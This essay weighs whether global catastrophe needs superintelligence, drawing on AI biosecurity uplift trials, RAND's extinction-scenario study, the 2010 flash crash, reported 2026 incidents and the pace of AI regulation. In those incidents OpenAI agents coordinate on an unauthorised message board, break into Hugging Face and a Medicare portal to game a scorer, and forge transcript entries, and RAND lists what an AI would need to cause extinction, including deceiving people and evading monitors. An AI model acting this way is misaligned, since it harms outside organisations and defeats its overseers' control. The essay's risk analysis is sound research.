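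Other features of the trial could make its results overstate or understate the risk. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. But the participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40 per cent of those with access to the models never showed them a picture of their work. The trial also didn't test experts, who are better at asking precise questions and spotting wrong answers.

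### Results from newer tests

AI helps beginners much more when they work only at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI outperformed some experts as well as novices with only the internet. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. It also reports that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners.

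The large AI companies set thresholds, levels of ability at which their own policies require stricter safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under such safeguards in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold for biological weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's own trial, in which Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 2.53 and Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, by 1.70. Opus 4 gave a large advantage in that trial but no clear advantage in Hong and colleagues' trial, a different kind of test in which it was one of the models used.

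A newer developer's finding is more reassuring but rests on less evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan involving a dangerous virus. Some used an early version of Reflection's model Beam, and others used an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. However, the sample was small, one participant's result was far from the rest, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The trial also mainly compared the two models, so it is better suited to showing that Beam helps novices little more than Kimi K3 does than to showing that both are harmless. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models but has not reported results from them.

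Some biologists think that people rely too much on beginners' lack of practical skill to prevent misuse. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), by SecureBio scientists, argues that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. By contrast, Digi24 quotes Filippa Lentzos of King's College London as saying that AI amplifies existing expertise, and reports that experts see the more immediate risk in organisations that already have laboratories and scientists.

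AI has probably not yet turned millions of people into potential attackers. It may be adding moderately trained people to a small group of experts, a smaller change that a trial with beginners would miss. Parry and colleagues' forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that causes at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage. They put it at 0.3 per cent, and at 0.2 per cent after seeing the trial's result. When asked to imagine a new trial in which half of the people with AI succeeded, they raised it to 1.3 per cent. In their estimate, a tenfold rise in success thus made such an outbreak only about four times as likely, presumably because an attacker also needs materials and a motive.

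### How much time an outbreak leaves

If infections double every four days, an outbreak grows from a thousand cases to a billion in twenty doublings, or eighty days. No real outbreak keeps up that pace, because frightened people stay at home and the virus runs out of people to infect. Still, the warning window is weeks or months long.

The response to COVID-19 was the fastest of its kind. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine less than eleven months later. By then, governments had reported about 1.5 million deaths. Lockdowns work within weeks, but they only delay infections. A virus as contagious as COVID-19 and many times as lethal could cause a global catastrophe before a vaccine existed, even if the attacker did nothing more after releasing it.

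The best time to prevent an engineered pandemic is before any pathogen is released. Sella Nevo of RAND, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, thinks the window for building preventive infrastructure is open now. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States has imposed new rules on orders of synthetic DNA, according to an article from *Science* listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Both governments are responding before the danger has killed anyone, and no government responded that early to lead or carbon dioxide.

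### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND tried to work out how AI could kill every human. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American). They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and looked for scenarios that would disprove it. They did not ask whether an AI would want to kill everyone.

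For nuclear war they found no such scenario, even if an AI launched every warhead in the world.

The researchers consider pathogens a plausible extinction threat. They think someone could probably design pathogens that kill nearly everyone they reach. But a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and the researchers think a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to find and kill them by other means.

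Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, since people could move towards the poles, but deliberately heating the planet might. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries, and the researchers calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them would make the Earth uninhabitable. Making that much would take centuries at the rate the world once produced CFCs. To do it faster, an AI would need a huge chemical industry and would have to hide it from international monitors.

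None of these scenarios could happen by accident, Vermeer writes. An AI would have to

- set itself the goal of causing extinction
- gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough
- keep working after society had collapsed, so that it could finish off the survivors.

He thinks somebody could create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally, but that an attempt would fail if the AI lacked any one of them. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project on its own.

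RAND's method has two weaknesses. If three people can't think of a way to do something, that is only limited evidence that a superintelligence couldn't do it. The study also starts from specific weapons, but an AI that had already taken power wouldn't depend on any single weapon, because it could pursue survivors indefinitely. Still, the study's list of requirements is useful for judging human attackers. A cult can have the goal and recruit helpers, but it would probably fail the last requirement because its members would be caught up in the collapse they had caused. A group that only wanted to kill hundreds of millions of people wouldn't need to meet that requirement.

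### Dangerous technology without superintelligence

The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme decades before AI chatbots became available. As with nuclear weapons, ordinary human intelligence was enough, but it took the resources of a state, and AI might lower that cost.

Some of the AI systems that could make it easier to engineer a pandemic are nowhere near superintelligent. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used specialised models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked, according to Hindustan Times. Such models can be small by industry standards, and they have no general intelligence. The new viruses are harmless to people, and a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic would be much harder to design. According to an article in War on the Rocks, AI already lets moderately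 skilled people do some work that used to require experts, but it can't invent entirely new viruses, and attackers still depend on suppliers of biological materials.

An AI-assisted pandemic on the scale of 1918 would not need anything close to superintelligence, but whether people with present or slightly better tools could reach Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent is much less certain. Technologies that nobody has yet imagined are the most likely to depend on very capable AI, and they could arrive sooner if AI takes over much of scientific research. Extinction is different because RAND's last requirement is the ability to keep acting after civilisation has gone. Meeting it would take a machine that can manage without people, though not necessarily a superintelligence.

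## Failures at machine speed: the 2010 flash crash and the 2026 agent incidents

An engineered virus would leave people weeks or months to respond. Software can leave them minutes. The US stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 and a series of break-ins by AI agents in 2026 show how quickly automated systems far below superintelligence can do harm, and how long people take to stop them. (An AI agent is a system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.)

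### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling because investors were worried about Greek debt. The official account of what happened next is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that regulate US futures and share trading. At 2.32 pm a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The fund's program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. An earlier sale of the same size had taken the fund more than five hours, but this one took twenty minutes.

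Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms that use computers to trade within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. At 2.41 they began to sell what they had bought. Their selling raised trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, and the E-Mini fell about 3 per cent in four minutes. By 2.45 the high-frequency traders were mostly trading contracts with each other. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Offers to buy shrank to less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds.

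A simple model (not from the official report) shows why the program's rule was dangerous. Suppose other investors trade B contracts a minute, the program sells s, and each contract it sells changes hands often enough to add m contracts to the volume. A minute later the program sells

0.09 × (B + m × s).

If m is 5, the program's sales settle at about 16 per cent of B. If m is more than 1/0.09, or about 11, each round of selling is larger than the last until the program runs out of contracts.

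Twenty-eight seconds after 2.45, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, although the fund's program kept selling until 2.51. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports its claim. The main share indices, already down more than 4 per cent, had lost another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes, but they closed only about 3 per cent down.

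Automatic stops had the opposite effect on individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for faulty data. Some traders feared a disaster they had not yet heard about. Others went back to trading by hand and couldn't keep up with almost ten times the usual volume. The exchanges stayed open while these firms withdrew one by one, so some sellers found no real buyers. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 pm, and after the market closed the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades.

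### A response in five seconds

The futures exchange's pause worked before anyone had explained the crash. Regulators published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash and full findings after almost five months, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. In 2015 US prosecutors added another possible cause when they charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he never meant to fill, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders.

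CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton called for "deep breath mechanisms" that would briefly halt trading, in his *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*. Regulators soon introduced automatic halts for individual shares. They later lowered the threshold for halting the whole US share market from a 10 per cent fall to 7 per cent. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) records four market-wide halts in March 2020.

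People can therefore cut the response lag to seconds if they agree on the response beforehand and leave a machine to carry it out. Governments and exchanges still need months to negotiate the rules, but they can do so before the next crash. This works only when somebody has foreseen the harm and stopping is safe. A stock market can pause for fifteen minutes with little harm, but in a flash war neither side could be sure that the other had stopped too.

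### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the test in an environment meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet. For 198 of the test's 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer, and some of those tasks were impossible.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three researchers to study what the agents did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without any human telling them to. Their main goal was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked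 so that they could trick it. OpenAI's own summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), puts more weight on a search for ready-made solutions, and says the effort did nothing for the agents' scores because they had misunderstood how the scorer worked.

Cooperation spread quickly. In a shorter account under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that more than 50 agents were posting within a few hours of the first message. Later, one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, and hundreds of agents were using that method within hours.

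Karnofsky's argument that AI systems could defeat humanity by sheer numbers assumes that the copies would coordinate, which was its weakest assumption. Here agents did coordinate, without their developer's permission, and two different models took part. But they got in each other's way, and some ignored requests to wait. Their messages were also in OpenAI's own systems, where staff could have read them.

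During the attack, from 11 to 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alarm about its own systems went off on 19 July, and the next day its staff linked the agents to Hugging Face. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI's staff discovered their responsibility only after contacting Hugging Face about what they had found. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack.

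OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June an alarm led staff to a test in which agents were doing the same, but the staff saw no need to stop it. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of part of an internal system. They repaired it and resumed the tests two days later. OpenAI says the leaders handling that incident didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant.

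Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. If the warning window opened with the May observation, it lasted about 46 days before the attack began, and the response lag was 60 days. Both periods were long enough for staff to meet many times, but they ran out of time because they treated each warning as a separate technical fault.

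An automatic response might have helped. OpenAI says the monitoring it uses for its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but the tests ran without it. OpenAI now wants safeguards that work "at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

### The Medicare portal

The incident at Hugging Face came to light within days because the company noticed it, but a smaller break-in three weeks earlier went unnoticed for much longer. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the rest from documents the government tabled in parliament in November.

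The agent seems to have taken about an hour. OpenAI reviewed billions of agent runs and had recorded the incident by 12 August, but it did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September. The agency's security staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

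In SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says the agent is not believed to have accessed personal information. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, he complains that OpenAI took "way too long" to tell the government, and his deputy calls the impact "relatively minor".

| Time from the start of the harm | Flash crash | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
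|---|---|---|---|
| Harm ends | about 20 minutes | about 3 days | about 1 hour |
| Exchange or developer knows | at once | 9 days | up to 55 days |
| Measures to stop or repair it | under 5 minutes | 9 days | 88 days |

The crash was by far the fastest of the three harms, and it also got the fastest response, because thousands of people were watching prices and the exchange already had a rule for a sudden fall. The Medicare portal held little that anyone would miss, so nobody was watching it closely. Better detection would have saved more time there than faster repairs. OpenAI could also have shortened the delay by a month if it had written the email in August.

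### Pauses and calls to slow down

The Hugging Face incident led AI companies to pause some training and testing. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and delayed some of its most advanced training runs. According to its post *Path to Astra*, the largest stayed on hold until 28 August. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

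On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to let in evaluators too. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied, in remarks reported by ETV Bharat, that the industry as a whole need not slow down. The Associated Press quoted President Donald Trump as vowing never to "stifle" AI.

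OpenAI's new safeguards didn't prevent another incident. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot despite limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training and testing that involved its most capable models using software tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to the discovery that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

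The Australian government set up a taskforce and, by December, was planning an AI safety law for 2027. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to look for the root causes of such incidents, work that could take weeks or months. The Hugging Face inquiry was much narrower. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They had so many records that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

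### Did the warnings work?

A defender of the rate argument can point to the speed of these changes, which no adversary prevented. Within three months of the attack, two leading companies had paused work that was valuable to them, and one had given up a product launch. OpenAI also seems to have become quicker. It shut down the main model 60 days after the first observation in May, but announced a wider pause within five days of the September incident.

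But the warnings that prompted action were harms that had already happened. In May and June, when staff saw only that agents were exchanging messages, they let the work continue. Negotiations on the ozone treaty similarly had no real urgency until scientists found the ozone hole. Learning from harm in this way is tolerable if the first serious incident is always small enough to survive.

The known incidents are also a biased sample. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only because the attack on Hugging Face prompted it to review old records, and nobody knows how many other break-ins have gone undetected in such reviews. Records may also become less reliable. Wijk and colleagues found false entries made by agents in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. These entries were small and easy to spot, and seem to have been meant to fool the scorer rather than people.

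Small incidents are more reassuring if people learn from each one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the next serious event has a 1 per cent chance of being a catastrophe and is otherwise a small incident. If people learn enough from each incident to halve the chance that the next event is a catastrophe, the total risk never exceeds about 2 per cent, however many incidents follow. If the added risk from more capable systems cancels out the lessons, the chance stays at 1 per cent each time and the total reaches 50 per cent after about seventy incidents. One summer of pauses is too little evidence to tell which case is closer to the truth, especially since companies can end voluntary pauses whenever they like.

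### How far from catastrophe

None of these events came close to a global catastrophe. The flash crash distorted prices for about twenty minutes, and even then over 98 per cent of shares traded within 10 per cent of their earlier price. The AI agents copied code and data but did no known physical harm. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, says in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Many agents stopped on 12 July because their runs ended, and OpenAI could shut down the rest because it owned or controlled the computers they ran on.

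A much larger failure occurred without AI agents in 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The crashes grounded flights and forced hospitals to postpone operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand, which took days. Microsoft estimated that the failure affected less than 1 per cent of Windows computers.

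To cause a global catastrophe, a failure of this kind would have to disable power, water or food distribution in many countries for weeks or months. It would probably have to damage equipment as well as software, since engineers can reinstall software but may wait more than a year for a large power transformer. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had no reason to do such damage. A government or terrorist group could give future agents a reason, or agents could cause the damage by accident if enough control systems shared the same flaw.

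Agents that kept running on computers outside their developer's control would be even more dangerous, because they could attack again while engineers were making repairs. They would need to be better at hacking and avoiding detection than the agents of July 2026, but not better than people at everything.

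## How fast AI, its use and its regulation are moving

In the Hugging Face attack, software acted faster than the people supervising it could respond, but a lapse at one company is weak evidence about society as a whole. People who reply to the rate argument claim more broadly that technology is speeding up enough for harm to happen faster than governments and other institutions can respond. Judging that claim requires knowing how fast AI systems become more capable, how fast people start using them, and how fast governments regulate them. These speeds can differ widely. A very capable system that nobody uses does little harm, and slow lawmaking matters less if firms are also slow to adopt the technology.

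### Why AI might take decades to change society

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change society gradually. They count electricity as a normal technology, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They separate four steps. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, early users try the products, and finally firms and institutions reorganise around them. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan gives large language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as an example of a product.

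Each step has its own speed limit. Factory owners who bought electric motors gained little at first, because they just replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers, which took about forty years.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence for slow uptake comes from uses where mistakes can do serious harm. They had earlier collected about fifty applications that predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, and none used the methods behind today's language models. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Self-driving cars took more than two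 decades to develop because developers couldn't safely put thousands of unproven cars on the road, whereas the program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself.

They also doubt that chatbots are an exception. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Prospect magazine sums up their forecast as "decades, not months" for most fields.

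If institutions adopt AI slowly, the rate argument is much stronger, because most of them would have years to watch a harm develop. But hospitals and courts are unusually careful users of technology, and a catastrophe is more likely to start with a careless or malicious user.

### The AI Futures Project's objections

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. Its reply to the essay, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that the least cautious users will set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but in one study it cites, 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving their hospital. In another study, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Developers aren't always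 cautious either. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an update, and its owner soon put it back into service.

The two sides are measuring different things. A doctor who consults ChatGPT once a month belongs to the 76 per cent but adds almost nothing to the share of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of importance, because an official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in a single session. Several news outlets suspected this had happened with the American tariffs of April 2025, but the government denied it. Hours of use are probably the better guide to AI's effect on economic growth, but a few hours in the wrong place could be enough to cause a pandemic or a war.

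In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the most important users of AI are AI companies, governments and armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. That is a reasonable limit for an essay, but it means their forecast is no reason to worry less about automated military decisions.

The two sides also disagree about what limits AI's progress. Narayanan and Kapoor think that new knowledge about medicine or society will require experiments on people, and that societies won't let AI developers scale these up quickly. The AI Futures Project points out that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. It concludes that self-driving cars took decades because AI learns inefficiently from data, and that this could improve. A commenter who has taught adults to ride motorcycles objects that learners may already have much of the skill, in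 brain circuits that evolved for balance and movement. In any case, learning more efficiently from data wouldn't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will ever do much better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because they believe people are already close to the limit in both. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to lie at the human level, and later evidence on persuasion supports its view. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't quite acting against one's own interests, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion may still hold in a narrow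 form.

Narayanan and Kapoor's approach to safety relies mainly on auditing, monitoring and other ordinary controls. The AI Futures Project thinks these will help while AI is close to human ability but would not stop a superintelligence, just as a good password would not stop a determined spy agency. The July 2026 incident doesn't settle the disagreement, because OpenAI had suitable monitoring but hadn't applied it to the tests.

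Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk because its true probability may be zero, and they think nobody has a sound basis for estimating it. The AI Futures Project replies that experts disagree as much about nuclear war, with two groups of skilled forecasters differing tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. It adds that in early 2020 many people dismissed a COVID-19 pandemic as speculative. Even if dangerous AI were fifty years away, it would want governments to start preparing now, as they should have done with antibiotic resistance. This last argument doesn't depend on technology moving fast, because people would need to start early if the response took decades.

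### The dispute since then

In a September 2025 guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view that the main limits on AI's effects lie in deployment. They would expect slow effects even if AI learned to improve itself. Their critics therefore have to show that AI will improve quickly, and that either people will use it quickly or it can do great harm inside the companies that build it.

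*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique by oliviahelens, argues that a transformation can be slow and still be unprecedented. A LessWrong reader remarked that the piece repeated the AI Futures Project's points, and oliviahelens replied that it was interesting to see them made with different evidence a year later. Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. It mocks forecasters who treat advanced AI as a philosopher's stone that will dissolve human institutions.

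The AI Futures Project's views haven't moved closer to those of its opponents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists a forecast that the project published in November 2026, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

### Capability and use

METR measures how capable AI systems are by the length of the tasks they can finish. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, this "time horizon" was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

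METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model can complete half the time. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Later estimates, including one in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, put the doubling time nearer four months. At that pace the correction amounts to about a month of progress, so it barely affects the trend. The shortage of tasks hard enough to test the newest models is a more serious limit. In May 2026 METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that it couldn't measure reliably beyond that. A 50 per cent success rate is also far too low for a hospital to leave a system unsupervised.

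Firms have been much slower to adopt AI than AI has been to improve. In a US Census Bureau survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. With a doubling time of four months, AI's time horizon would have quadrupled in that time. At the survey's rate of six percentage points a year, half of American firms would be using AI around 2031. They may get there sooner, because adoption often speeds up after a slow start, but the survey also counts firms that use AI only a little.

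The effects of that use are harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

AI capabilities have grown far faster than ordinary businesses' use of them, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. AI companies themselves are the exception, as they have few regulators to satisfy and know how to use their own products.

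### AI that does AI research

Anthropic's staff used early chatbots to write short snippets of code. The company now says that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code it approves, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports another Anthropic figure, that the share of research and development AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. OpenAI's median researcher spent almost nothing on AI in February and about $600 a day in late August, according to a chart that Willison (2026) discusses.

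All of these figures come from companies with products to sell, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work AI had led. Counting code or dollars also doesn't measure progress. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

METR has since tested AI on a small piece of real research, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made the training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spent roughly 16 hours on each one per cent gain in speed, an estimate METR calls very uncertain. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, then tried to improve on a record from March 2026 and made only small contributions. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) note in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that several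 experts think autonomous AI has so far found only the easiest improvements.

Chan and colleagues consider it possible that AI will soon speed up its own development so much that years of progress take months or less. They write that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI will be able to carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

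They discuss several things that could slow this down. Good ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more. They assess the first of these with a number r, the "returns to research effort". After full automation, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. A study they cite estimates r at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held progress back, progress would be ten times as fast after about eighteen months. They acknowledge that the evidence on whether computing power would limit progress is mixed.

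### Is the feedback self-sustaining?

Cunningham and his eight co-authors, most of them economists, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more human researchers or more computing power. In their model it could if

a × b × c > 1.

Here a is the return to research, b is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra point of AI capability, and c is the number of points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. The points are on an index from the research organisation Epoch AI. They set a at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They set c at about 6.5, so the threshold for b is 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. They estimate that b has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

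The product is about 0.6 on these figures, so the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the calculation is rough and that b seems to be rising. Two of them write in a METR note (2026) that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Feedback below the threshold can still matter a great deal. If the product stays at G and other inputs grow steadily, a little algebra (not in the paper) shows that feedback multiplies the long-run rate of algorithmic progress by

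1 / (1 − G).

The acceleration is 2.5-fold for G = 0.6 and tenfold for G = 0.9. Even if a tenfold acceleration needed ever more chips to continue, that would be little help to a society that couldn't adapt to it.

Faster AI research doesn't necessarily speed up the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful across the economy. AI might improve quickly at tasks that a computer can check automatically and much more slowly at the rest. That would fit the rapid change in AI laboratories today and the little change measured elsewhere. This pattern would be less reassuring for computer security, where attackers can also check automatically whether they have succeeded.

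### The timetable of AI law

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt so far to regulate AI in general.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law |
| December 2023 | Negotiators for Parliament and member states agree on it |
| August 2024 | The law enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans on a few uses begin to apply |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models |
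| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in products such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act had no special rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, so lawmakers had to add such rules during the negotiations. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. From December 2026 the amending law also bans using AI to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

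The main duties for high-risk uses will therefore start more than six and a half years after the proposal. Europe began before AI had done much visible damage and has moved faster than regulators did on leaded petrol or CFCs, but AI is advancing faster than the rules. The delay for uses such as hiring is sixteen months, during which AI's time horizon would grow sixteenfold if it doubled every four months.

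China has moved faster. It published draft rules for public generative AI services in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, and the final rules took effect that August. The government could act quickly because it didn't need to win over an independent parliament. The rules mostly covered the content chatbots produce, so they aren't evidence that China could respond as quickly to a dangerous capability.

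A law can also take effect in time but fail to cover the problem. California's law on advanced AI took effect in January 2026, and New York's follows in January 2027. But Chan and colleagues write that existing reporting rules either don't properly cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies must measure. They want governments to prepare emergency plans because AI development could accelerate too fast for normal lawmaking to keep up. The companies arranged their pauses in the summer of 2026 within days or weeks, but no law required the pauses.

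Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change, but that is not a reason to put off all regulation. A review on the legal website Jotwell notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

### Does the reply need a superintelligence after all?

The most dramatic forecasts create a difficulty for anyone who cites accelerating technology against the rate argument. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts a century of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, a thirty-year response would span what used to be three centuries of change. But the paper attributes the acceleration to AI that can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. If only machines that outdo the best scientists could speed up progress this much, citing the forecast against the rate argument would assume something close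 to a superintelligence, which is what the rate argument says a catastrophe requires.

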